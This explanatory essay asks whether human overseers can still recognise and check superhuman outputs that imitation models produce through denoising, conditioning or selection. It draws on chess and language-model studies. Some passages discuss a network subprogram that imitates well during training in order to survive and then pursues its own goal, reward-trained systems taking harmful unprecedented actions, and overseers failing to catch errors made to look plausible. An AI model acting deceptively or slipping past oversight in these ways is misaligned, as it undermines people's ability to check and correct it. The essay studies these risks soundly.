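# Whether people can still read and check superhuman outputs obtained by denoising, conditioning or selecting human-like ones

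## Imitation, its safety argument and what legible means

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a task by predicting what people do when faced with it. An imitation model is trained only to predict what people would say or do in a given situation. Large language models begin as imitation models, because they are first trained to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection, most of it written by people. People who work on AI safety are interested in imitation because a model that copies people should behave roughly as they do, and people have a lifetime's practice at reading and judging one another. But developers want better-than-human work, and they have several ways to get it from an imitation model. People disagree about how familiar the model's behavior remains when developers use these methods.

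### How an imitation model learns, and its apparent ceiling

The usual imitation model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable parameters. In training, the network is given a situation from the historical record, such as the opening words of a letter, and assigns a probability to each thing the writer might have put next. The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of what the writer actually wrote, and repeats this process across the whole record. The model's base distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs after training, before anyone does anything to improve those outputs.

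Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models of this kind on human chess games from the website Lichess. They wrote each game as a string of characters and had the network predict the next character, without giving it the rules, the board position or the players' ratings. This procedure does not reward good moves. If players of a certain strength overlook a threat one time in ten, the model that best predicts them will overlook it equally often.

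That suggests a ceiling, and Zhang and colleagues prove one for an idealised case with unlimited data and a fixed group of experts, each equally likely to have supplied the answer to any question. A perfect imitator then gives every answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it, so its expected score is the average of their expected scores and can't exceed the best expert's. If three players' moves are worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 points on average, the imitator's moves are worth 0.6.

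The proof assumes that the experts are equally likely to turn up on every question, but in real text they are not, because people write mostly about what they know. It also assumes sampling from the unmodified base distribution, which nobody has to do.

### Why imitating people might be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a model's likeness to people protects against human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then accept its extinction. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of anyone, and easy to tell from a real person. Because imitation models are trained to be hard to tell from people, a highly advanced one, which presumably imitates well, would very likely not behave that way.

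Cohen and Hutter infer from this that anyone who predicts catastrophe from an imitation model should carefully defend every step of the argument, and they spend most of the paper on six attempts to do so. One, which they trace to David Krueger, starts from the claim that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is simpler than "achieve it as a human would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might therefore settle on the simpler one and plan without human restraint. They reply that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a result, so the data would count heavily against the simpler explanation.

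In another of the six, a subprogram with its own goal could arise inside the network, imitate well during training to survive, and act on its goal later. Cohen and Hutter answer that the only useful thing such a subprogram could do in training is approve the output of whichever part of the network actually predicts people. A constant "yes" would do just as well, so further training should remove the rest of the subprogram. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how engineers build the network.

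Cohen and Hutter's answer to Gwern Branwen applies more directly to getting superhuman work out of imitation. Branwen imagined a model that takes itself to be the superintelligent machine in a story and acts accordingly. They point out that a human author cannot write a plan that would really conquer the world, so a model that imitates the author will only write a person's idea of a superintelligence's plan.

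The observation about control is the weaker of the two opening observations. Nobody has conquered humanity, but since nobody has had the means, history is a poor guide to what people would do with them. This hardly matters for a model of ordinary human ability, which also lacks the means, but it begins to matter when the model is more capable than people. The observation that few people would accept extinction is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's lack of power.

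### Where the argument stops

All of this applies to faithful imitation. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitation models with long-term planning agents, which developers train for competence instead of human likeness and which Cohen and Hutter consider an extinction risk. An imitation model could still exceed human performance without becoming such an agent. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* points out that a faithful simulation of a person could run faster as hardware improves, and so become superhuman in effect while each of its thoughts remained human.

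Developers mostly want more from a model than speed. The blog post *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* describes a common practice in reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model imitates people until it sometimes succeeds, then learns from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from theirs.

A natural compromise is to train for reward while penalising the system for drifting away from an imitation model. The usual penalty is KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this does not reliably preserve the good conduct of the people in the data. In a situation unlike anything it has seen, a good predictor cannot rule out actions that a person would never take, so it gives them some probability. Suppose a bookkeeper would never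 wire the firm's money to a stranger, but the imitation model, not knowing this, puts the chance at one in a thousand. A system that wires the money one time in a thousand incurs no penalty, because it matches the imitation model, even though its KL divergence from the bookkeeper is infinite. Training for reward can then make such an action more likely wherever the reward outweighs the penalty.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that this gap is worse than it sounds. Once something unprecedented has happened, some strategy earns nearly the maximum reward while its total KL divergence from the predictor stays under a bound. That bound depends largely on how short a description of the goal and the unprecedented event can be. More human data helps only by making simple unprecedented events scarcer, which happens extremely slowly. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor and an optimiser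 clever enough to find the dangerous strategy. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model for reward while keeping it close to an existing predictive model, Mixtral-8x7B, and got behaviour that they call bad but not catastrophic. Closeness to an imitation model therefore doesn't guarantee safety, though mild optimisation for reward might still be harmless, depending on how it is done.

Three pushes matter most, and all of them can leave the original training alone and change only what comes out:

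- Denoising favours the output that the imitated people most often agree on, so that their individual mistakes cancel.
- Conditioning gives the model a context, such as a prompt or a quality label, and samples what it predicts would follow.
- Selection generates several outputs and keeps those that score best with a selector, which may be a person, a program or a learned model.

Cohen and Hutter's safety argument depends on the output being something a person would plausibly have done. Denoising, conditioning and selection each change the probability of that in a different way, so the argument does not settle whether any of them is safe.

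### Recognisable, checkable, understandable

The argument from imitation also leaves out the overseer, the person or group who must judge whether an output is good and safe to act on. Even if a person might have produced an output, it doesn't follow that a person can judge it. The word "legible" tends to blur this distinction because it covers three different properties.

An output is recognisable if a competent person could plausibly have produced it. It is understandable if the overseer can see why it works, not only that it does. Checkability applies more to a set of outputs than to a single one. A set is checkable if the overseer accepts the correct outputs and rejects the incorrect ones.

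Most human work is both understandable and checkable, but an output can be one without the other. Suppose a computer produces a proof that runs to thousands of pages of formal logic, and a small, trusted program confirms every line. An overseer with that program can check the proof, but no mathematician would have written it, and nobody learns why the theorem is true by reading it. A swindler's prospectus, by contrast, is entirely human writing, and an investor can understand every sentence but still can't tell the prospectus from an honest one.

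Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, give checkability a precise form. They did the work at OpenAI, on school mathematics problems with known answers. Their set-up has a prover, which is a model that writes solutions, and a verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. Two conditions have to hold together:

- **Completeness:** on every problem, the helpful prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
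- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same class could produce, including a prover that sets out to fool it.

A verifier must both accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones, because it could meet either requirement alone by accepting everything or rejecting everything. Neither people nor neural networks fully meet these conditions, so Kirchner and colleagues use looser ones. The helpful prover should usually be right, and the verifier should accept most of its correct solutions but few of the wrong solutions an adversary can produce with limited effort.

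The soundness condition is far more demanding than ordinary proofreading because it must hold against an adversary. An overseer may catch nearly all the errors people make by accident and still miss errors that have survived a filter for plausibility. So how sound a check is depends on where the work comes from, as well as on the overseer's skill and time. This is a reason to doubt that experience of judging human work transfers to optimised outputs, even when they look human.

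Kirchner and colleagues use "legible" for something close to checkable. They keep it apart from explanation, by which they mean an account of how the model reached its answer, and they hold that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. For arithmetic that seems right. It is harder to apply to a business strategy or a research plan, where no answer key exists and seeing why the thing should work may be the only check on offer. (Training a model to be checkable is possible, at some cost in accuracy.)

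### Four grades of superhuman

The difficulty of checking also depends on how far the model surpasses people. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) distinguishes four grades of "superhuman" by the human error that a model must match or beat. He measures error as the squared difference between an answer and the truth.

An invented example shows how they differ. Ana and Ben each estimate the heights of two towers, both 100 metres tall. Ana says 100 and 130. Ben says 120 and 100. Ana's average squared error is 450 and Ben's is 200.

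| Grade | Error the model must match or beat | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of individual people's errors | 325 |
| Medium | The error of people's averaged answer | 162.5 |
| Strong | The error of the best single person | 200 |
| Super-strong | The error of the best person on each question | 0 |

Medium and strong have no fixed order. Here the averaged answers, 110 and 115, do better than Ben, but if Ben had been right about both towers, he would have beaten the average. Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily reach weak, medium and strong performance by reducing noise and combining different people's expertise. To reach super-strong performance, a model would have to do more. It might join pieces of knowledge that no one person holds, start from assumptions that fit the world better than human ones, or exploit tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgments without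 being able to state it. Super-strong performance makes little sense on some tasks. For example, if a sentence means what people take it to mean, no model can understand it better than everybody.

Cunningham writes about accuracy, but his grades also matter for oversight. If a model is below super-strong, then on average across the questions, someone would have answered at least as well as the model, and that person is an obvious judge of its answer. The overseer still has to find that person. If a model beats even the best person on each question, no such judge exists, and its answers have to be checked without anyone who already knew them.

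### Two views of what the pushes do

One view holds that the improved outputs stay within recognisable human strategies. Each method uses a model that has learned what people do, and the methods differ only in which part of that behaviour they bring out. Denoising favours the choice people make most often. Conditioning on a well-chosen prompt shifts the prediction towards more skilled people, and selection picks out unusually good attempts from among ordinary ones. On this view, the result resembles an expert's work with the mistakes removed, which other experts can assess.

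Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) partly support this in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They think that text written only by humans, even rare and unlikely ones, is probably fairly safe for a model to predict, and they call careful conditioning the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work from a language model. Zhang and colleagues show that a denoised imitator can outplay the people it learned from, but they don't claim that its play is safe or easy to read.

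The opposing view holds that conditioning and selection produce behaviour that overseers cannot evaluate. Much of the case for it also comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They argue that when someone asks for work beyond what people are likely to produce, the model is more likely to predict that an AI wrote it, and the safety of human text then no longer applies. Selection raises a separate worry because it keeps whatever scores well, and an error that the selector cannot detect scores as well as a real improvement.

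Much of the disagreement is about where the base distribution's improbable outputs come from. If they are mostly the work of rare people, a method that favours them produces unusual human work, which a sufficiently good overseer can assess. If they mostly reflect the model's own uncertainty, as in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, or its predictions of authors who are not human, such a method can depart from human behaviour quite quickly. Denoising instead favours outputs the model already rates as most probable, so its results are the most likely to stay recognisable.

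## Denoising: how the most common human choice can beat every human

The usual way to denoise a model's output is to lower the sampling temperature, which makes the model favour its most probable output more strongly. Denoising needs no new training, scoring or carefully worded prompt. A model trained to imitate mediocre chess players can beat all of them this way, because the players tend to agree on good moves but many of their mistakes differ.

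### Lowering the temperature as a vote

At temperature 1, a model samples from its base distribution. At any other temperature T, the sampling program raises each probability p to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

Suppose an imitation model assigns 40% probability to a good chess move and 10% to each of six different blunders. Sampled at temperature 1, it blunders 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the program squares the probabilities, so the good move's 0.40 becomes 0.16 and each blunder's 0.10 becomes 0.01. The good move now has 0.16 out of a total of 0.22, or 73%. At temperature 0.25 the program takes fourth powers, and the good move reaches 98%. Lowering the temperature favors the good move, even though the blunders started with a larger combined share, because the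 good move is more likely than any single blunder.

Zhang and colleagues worked out when this is enough to beat the best of the imitated experts. In Proposition 1, they show that under unmodified sampling the imitator only matches its experts' average score. At a lower temperature, the model no longer simply averages its experts, so it can score above that average.

Proposition 2 gives the exact condition. Consider the version of the model that always picks its most probable output. If that version beats the best expert, then there is some temperature below 1 at which the model also does, and it keeps doing so at every lower temperature. If that version doesn't beat the best expert, no such temperature exists. (Zhang and colleagues define temperature with a slightly different formula, but both formulas converge on the most probable output as the temperature approaches zero, and the proof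 needs only that.)

Propositions 3 and 4 describe two situations in which the condition holds. In Proposition 3, a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random. The random picks spread evenly over all the options, so the best answer remains the most common choice, and the denoised imitator performs as the expert would without slips. Denoising can therefore work with many attempts by one person and doesn't strictly require a crowd.

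In Proposition 4, each of several experts is perfect in one area and guesses at random everywhere else. With ten experts and 30 possible answers, the nine guessers together give every answer 3% of the vote, and the one who knows adds 10% to the right answer, bringing it to 13%. One knowledgeable person in ten is enough to win the vote, provided the others really are guessing.

Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winning choice needs only more support than any other. It can even win when nobody makes it more than half the time. One player might find the right move 40% of the time and otherwise attack too early, while another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise retreats. Their average gives the right move 40% and each error 30%, so the denoised model always plays the right move.

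This depends on the mistakes being scattered. Suppose instead that one tempting blunder gets 45% of the choices, the good move still gets 40%, and five other blunders get 3% each.

| Temperature | Good move when blunders are scattered | Good move when one blunder is shared | The shared blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 44% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 24% | 76% |

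Even here, lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the good move slightly more likely, because it nearly eliminates the rare blunders. Lowering it further makes the good move less likely. Close to zero, the model almost always makes the shared blunder, whereas ordinary sampling finds the good move in two games out of five.

### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with ChessFormer, a set of chess models with 50 million parameters each. They took about a billion games played on Lichess in 2023 and trained each model only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Their blog post puts an average player's rating at around 1500, so the lowest cap leaves only weak players.

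To measure each model's strength, they had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The models could output illegal moves, but a model that failed five times in a row to produce a legal move lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, which in practice means always playing the most probable move, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, roughly 500 and 200 points above the strongest players they had learned from. The third model did not pass its cap of 1500.

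Lowering the temperature helped mainly by preventing serious mistakes in a few critical positions, which is also how many human beginners improve. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the weakest model had played at the lowest temperature and compared each of its moves with 100 moves it might have sampled at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%, but in some positions the gain was above five points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%, so about 70% still differed.

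To explain why the third model failed, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy 2000-rated one. Better players may make fewer accidental mistakes and share more of the same gaps in understanding. In positions that had come up more than 100 times, the recorded moves were less varied in the data with higher caps. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because there are only three models and the measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. A toy task gives some independent support. A simple model trained on the answers of five noisy experts beat the best of them when the experts' errors were diverse and the temperature was low.

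### Independent mistakes and shared ones

A cleaner test requires experts whose mistakes are independent by design. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, built such experts from a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking people, places and other entities. They replaced the real names with fictional ones so that their language model, GPT-2, couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. Each simulated expert had a fixed chance of having any given fact right. Otherwise, its version of the fact contained a random substitute of the same type, such as one country in place of another.

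With 100 experts who were each right on only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as the experts. The arithmetic is the same as in the chess example, since about 20 experts agree on the truth of a typical fact and the other 80 scatter over many falsehoods.

That result is an upper limit on what to expect from real people, because Abreu and colleagues drew each false belief independently. They point out that non-experts often share misconceptions. When many people have heard the same myth, their answers are not independent evidence.

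The cost of shared errors has a simple formula, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies to a common way of denoising language models on mathematics problems. A program asks one model the same question N times and takes the most common final answer. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two attempts, those attempts are worth only

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes. A million attempts would be worth 3.3, so asking more often soon stops helping. An obvious remedy is to give each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, in the hope that the errors will then differ. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that this did not work.

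Switching to different models may not be enough either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote missed many of those answers. Language models learn from overlapping text and may well share more errors than people do, though lawyers also learn from the same textbooks and may share errors too.

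### Why the gain runs out among stronger players

Chess offers a long-running test of how far real people's mistakes cancel out. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of neural networks that predict human moves. Each network learned from games in one rating band and chooses moves without searching ahead.

Maia 1100, the weakest Maia model, learned from players rated between 1100 and 1200 but plays at around 1500. Zhang and colleagues say this was the main inspiration for their work. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* explains it by comparing a game against Maia 1100 to one against a committee of 1100-rated players. The members average out one another's mistakes, but the committee still makes plenty of human-like blunders.

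The effect fades and then reverses among stronger players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that each successive Maia network improves much less than the players it imitates. The strongest network learned from players rated 1900 to 1999. Jacob and colleagues estimate that even at a low temperature it plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in the very fastest games, where people have almost no time to calculate.

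jk_182's blog post *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance* reports the same compression in tactical puzzles. Three Maia networks attempted 20,552 puzzles from Lichess. Counting puzzles where at least the first move was right, Maia 1100 performed at 1411, Maia 1500 at 1434 and Maia 1900 at 1435. An 800-point difference between the human players became a 24-point difference between the networks. Puzzle ratings and game ratings are on different scales, so these results can't show how far each network is above or below its players.

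Allie, a newer and larger model, shows a similar effect. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million human games and put several versions online to play against people. Against opponents rated 2500, about grandmaster level, the version that sampled its moves performed at 2136. A version that imitated a 2500-rated player and always chose the most probable move performed at 2260. Denoising added roughly 120 points but left the model about 240 points below the players it imitated.

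A single rating describes such a model badly. The same denoised version performed at only 1799 against opponents rated 1100. ChessFormer's ratings come entirely from games against Stockfish, so they might also have been different against people.

Two explanations for the fading gain seem likely. One is that stronger players' remaining mistakes are more often shared, and the other is that the networks imitate players imperfectly. The propositions assume a model that has learned the experts' probabilities exactly. But strong players choose many of their moves by calculating several moves ahead, and a network that doesn't calculate may fail to predict those choices, in which case its most probable move is no longer the one players choose most often. The exception for very fast games supports the second explanation, as does the fact that adding search to Maia makes it both stronger and better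 at predicting people.

Shared mistakes matter even for weak players, for whom averaging helps overall. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which its top move for the lowest-rated players is a blunder, costing over ten percentage points of winning probability, and its top move for higher-rated players is the best one available. At a low temperature, the model set to the lowest ratings would play all of these blunders. The researchers selected the positions for this pattern, so the total doesn't measure how often such positions occur in ordinary play.

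The network was capable of better moves in these positions. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only its final layer, its rate of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose from 14% to 83%. Changing the temperature can't produce a gain like that, because it only changes how often the model picks its top-ranked option, not which option ranks first.

### Recognisable choices, and what they cost

Because denoising doesn't reorder the options, its results should stay recognisable. If the model accurately imitates competent people, its most probable choice is the one they make most often in that situation, so a competent person could plausibly have made it. This argument needs only an accurate imitator and a situation like those in the data. It doesn't require anyone to trust the model's intentions or understand its inner workings.

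The probability of the most common choice varies. With 30 legal moves, the most common one could in principle have barely more than one thirtieth of the probability, but it usually has far more. The best measurement comes from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which describes Maia-3, a model with a different design from the similarly named ChessFormer. Maia-3's top move matched the human player's move in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from real games. Good players often disagree when a position has several reasonable moves, so the remaining 43% are not a sign that Maia-3 plays unlike a human.

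Denoising also removes rare insights, because lowering the temperature makes unusual choices less likely whether they are brilliant or careless. Suppose 5% of players would find a brilliant move and 40% would play a decent one. The decent move is eight times as likely at temperature 1, 64 times as likely at 0.5, and 4,096 times as likely at 0.25. A denoised model can therefore be more reliable than any of the experts it learned from and still never produce their most original ideas.

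This limits how superhuman such a model can become. On any one question, somebody could have given the denoised answer, but nobody could give the crowd's best-supported answer every time. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their results provide evidence only that a model can remove errors, not that it can find new solutions beyond the ability of a human expert.

Recognisable outputs aren't necessarily checkable, however. Denoising removes the mistakes that people make individually but keeps the ones they share. An overseer from the same population is likely to catch an individual mistake, having made a different one or none, but a shared mistake will look right to the overseer for the same reason that it looked right to everyone else. The total number of errors may fall a great deal, which is what matters for most purposes, but the errors that remain are unusually hard for that overseer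 to see. An outsider, a stronger expert or a chess engine would do better at finding them.

### Long chains of likely choices

The argument so far concerns single choices, but a game has dozens of moves and an essay has hundreds of words. Even if each step is the most natural one, the whole could be something no person would produce.

A denoised output can be very unlikely to come from any human and still resemble human work. If a player chose Maia-3's top move with a probability of 57% on each turn, independently, the chance of doing so 40 times in a row would be about one in six billion, but every particular 40-move game is extremely improbable. A fairer test is whether the whole output has a character that no human work has. In chess, always choosing the most popular move gives a game without individual lapses. Such games are rare among 1000-rated players but ordinary among better ones,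 so the denoised player resembles a stronger human player.

The evidence from games is mostly reassuring. ChessFormer's low-temperature games lasted 38 moves on average. If long runs of its most likely moves had led it into positions it couldn't handle, its rating should have dropped as the temperature fell, but it rose. This is evidence more about how strong its play was than about how humanlike it was.

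*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked at likeness to human play more directly. It paired Maia with Leela, a strong engine that learned by playing itself. The pair played against Stockfish, using one partner's recommendation at random on each turn. Leela's moves took Maia into positions that the humans it imitates would seldom reach. Maia's recommendations still showed most of the human biases examined, such as a tendency to overlook moves on the edges of the board, but not the expected reluctance to move pieces backwards. Leela made about half of the pair's moves, so the games did not test a chain of Maia's own choices, although they were probably a harder test of unfamiliar positions.

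In spring 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played a single game against anyone who wanted to join the other side, which chose each move by vote. Michigan Public (2025) reports that some 143,000 people took part and the game lasted more than six weeks. It ended in a draw after 32 moves. In TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, Carlsen calls the crowd's play "very, very sound". He thought the crowd might not have chosen the most enterprising moves but had kept to normal chess. The winning votes together looked to Carlsen like an ordinary, slightly cautious game, as the theory predicts.

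The same game shows that voting can offer little protection against shared mistakes. On the fifth move, 35% of the voters chose a blunder that would have lost a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of winning. Five coaches advised the voters, who also discussed what to play in more than 30,000 comments, so their choices weren't independent. This probably improved their play, but it makes the game a weaker test of denoising alone.

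The objection holds for writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that the words in human text were, on average, much less probable than those in text a program had chosen for its high probability. People seldom use predictable words for long before choosing a less likely, more informative one. The paper conjectures that people avoid stating the obvious, so text made as predictable as possible at every word breaks a basic habit of conversation. If so, even a perfect imitator would write unnaturally at a temperature near zero, since no writer always chooses the expected word.

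Early language models went wrong in this way. According to *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), GPT-2 repeated itself, most badly when it always chose the most likely next word. In a smaller test model, 62% of the predicted next words had appeared among the previous 128 words, compared with 49% in human text.

Better models looped less, but the problem returned in models that write out long chains of reasoning. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave several such models problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 word fragments appeared at least 20 times. All the open reasoning models they tested looped at low temperatures, with a small version of Qwen looping in 76% of its answers and a much larger version in 37%. One model, stuck on a counting problem, kept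 repeating a fact about alphabetical order that it had already established.

Their explanation shows how individually reasonable steps can add up to an unreasonable whole. Suppose that the source of the training data takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time, and that the learner can't tell the correct step apart from four other candidates. The learner's best policy in training is to split the 70% equally, giving each of the five candidates 14%. Restating the fact keeps its 30%, so it is now the most probable choice. At zero temperature, the learner restates the fact, faces the same decision again, and restates it again. A person might well restate a fact once, but under the source's own habits, twenty restatements in a row would have a probability of about one in 29 billion.

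Much of the looping therefore comes from imperfect imitation, not from denoising itself. Pipis and colleagues compared a small model with the larger one it had learned to copy. With no randomness in the sampling, the small model looped in 30% of its answers and the larger one in 4%. If the copy were perfect, the rates would match. These models learned largely from the writing of other AI systems, so they are only indirect evidence about imitating people, but the mechanism applies to any learner for which the right step is harder to predict than a safe one. Games are partly protected because the opponent keeps changing the position, while an essay writer has no outside interruption to break a loop.

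Looping is fairly harmless for an overseer as a way for text to stop being recognisable, because anyone can see that a page of repeated sentences is broken, and nobody is likely to act on it. Dull text that doesn't quite loop is harder to notice but still readable.

Developers can also avoid the problem by moving the vote to the final answer. A program can sample many complete solutions at an ordinary temperature, so that each one reads naturally, and take the most common answer. Any solution that reached that answer can serve as its explanation. But the vote denoises only the answer, so the explanation is still one ordinary sample and may contain mistakes.

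## Pooling expertise: answers that no single person could give

A vote gives the wrong answer when most people share a misconception, but an imitation model can still answer correctly if the few who know better write most of the text on the subject. It can sometimes also combine facts that different people wrote down to answer a question that none of them could. Both ways of pooling expertise depend mainly on what the model learned from its data, so they can work even at an ordinary temperature.

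### Answering as the people who know

Abreu and colleagues call the simpler of these routes "skill selection", in which the question determines whose knowledge the model draws on. Despite the name, this is different from generating several outputs and keeping the best, since the model may give only one answer.

The proof that an imitator cannot beat its best expert assumed that every expert was equally likely to have answered every question. Theorem 2.1 of Abreu and colleagues drops that assumption. With two experts, the model can beat both only if the one who knows more about a question also tends to be the one who writes about it. More exactly, the product of the first expert's lead in expected score on a question and the same expert's lead in the probability of having written the text must be positive on average over the test.

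Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal text and the doctor writes 80% of the medical text, a model that imitates the text scores 78%. If each writes half the text in both fields, it scores 60%, and if each writes 80% of the text in the other's field, it scores 42%. So the model beats both people only if each writes more of the text in their own field than the other does. That isn't sufficient, because if the lawyer also knew more medicine than the doctor, no mixture of their answers could beat the lawyer's.

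To test this, Abreu and colleagues divided their fictional knowledge graph into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated expert only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in some clusters. A setting called α controlled how strictly the experts kept to their fields. At α = 1, experts never wrote about a cluster they knew nothing about. At α = 0.8, they wrote down a fifth of their beliefs about such clusters, so an expert who knew 1% of the graph perfectly and nothing else would write roughly 20 false facts for every true one.

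The model's accuracy rose consistently as α went from 0.8 to 1, and with enough experts it came close to perfect at both levels of knowledge. But the experts' false beliefs were still random substitutes, so voting probably accounted for some of the accuracy. The experiment doesn't show how accurate the model would be if all the non-experts repeated the same myth.

Cunningham points out that the people who write most about a subject don't always know the most about it. A language model that answers questions about insects like an entomologist will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. When he wrote in 2023, GPT-4 would list the traits of Virgos matter-of-factly.

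Skill selection is easy to oversee in principle, because someone in the relevant field could have given the answer and can check it alone. Non-specialists may also be able to check it with help. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) proposed studying tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists cannot, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In their trial, people who chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model alone or people working unaided. This design relies on specialists to supply the right answers, so researchers can't use it to score overseers on questions whose answers no specialist knows.

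### Joining facts that nobody held together

Abreu and colleagues call this situation "skill generalization". They tested it with two-hop questions, which require two facts in sequence, such as "What award did the screenwriter of this film receive?" One expert knows who wrote the film, and another knows which award the screenwriter won. Each simulated expert knew one cluster of facts and made no mistakes. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the experts' single facts and on pairs of linked facts known to the same expert. They then asked it questions that required linking facts from different experts.

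The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing by simple shortcuts. More varied phrasing in the training text raised accuracy to 37%. When the model could write down the middle step, here the screenwriter's name, accuracy rose to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that writing the middle step turns the problem back into skill selection, since somebody knows the answer to each step.

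The researchers had a theoretical reason to expect better results. A learner can memorise every joined example separately, or it can store the single facts and one rule for joining them. Once the joined examples sufficiently outnumber the single facts, the rule is the simpler solution, and a learner biased towards simple solutions should learn it. The graph had about 54,500 single facts and the largest training set had 80,000 joined examples, so the model should have learned the rule unless the rule itself is complex. It still got most of the questions wrong, which suggests that real networks are less reliably biased towards simplicity than the argument requires.

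Other experiments also find that silent joining is fragile:

- Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four language models, including GPT-4o, invented facts about who married whom and where each spouse was born. Without written steps, the models joined separately learned facts no better than chance. They succeeded when the two facts had appeared in the same document or prompt, or when one was a real fact from the model's original training.
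- Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. For people who had never appeared in a joined example, the models got up to 97% of single facts right but only 1–2% of two-hop questions. None of the nine kinds of extra training text they tried changed this, although some worked well for people who had appeared in joined examples.
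- Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed networks that pass the middle fact explicitly to a second round of processing. Two of their three designs answered such questions almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When the researchers trained the networks to predict every word, as language models are, accuracy rose and then declined.

Scores elsewhere were near zero, but Abreu and colleagues reported 34%, perhaps because many of their middle entities had appeared in other joined examples. All these experiments use small models or artificial facts, so they don't show that the largest models can't join facts silently, and Balesni and colleagues' success with real facts suggests that they sometimes can. Still, when a model must write down the middle step, overseers can see where one person's knowledge ends and another's begins.

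### What two specialists can check

Cunningham calls joining "interpolation", and his mathematical model shows why checking each part may not be enough. In a version with crops, a soil chemist has seen a field yield 10 tonnes with fertiliser and irrigation, and 8 tonnes with irrigation alone. An irrigation engineer has also seen the 10-tonne yield, and 5 tonnes with fertiliser alone. Neither knows what the field yields without fertiliser or irrigation. An AI model that has learned from both subtracts 2 tonnes for the fertiliser and 5 for the irrigation from 10, and answers 3 tonnes.

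A panel of these two specialists could catch some errors. The chemist would object if the model had put the loss from leaving out fertiliser at 4 tonnes, and the engineer could correct the figure for irrigation. But the answer also assumes that the two effects can be added together. If the crop can't use fertiliser without irrigation, the unirrigated field yields 5 tonnes with or without fertiliser, so the right answer is 5. Both answers fit everything that either specialist has seen. They could check every figure they know and still approve a wrong total, unless one of them questioned the assumption or tried a plot with neither treatment.

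A group may be able to read and check an output that no single member could. Each part needs a member who can judge it, and someone must be able to judge how the parts fit together. Understanding is harder to share than checking, because a chemist who accepts an engineer's figure on trust knows that the answer has been approved but not why it is right.

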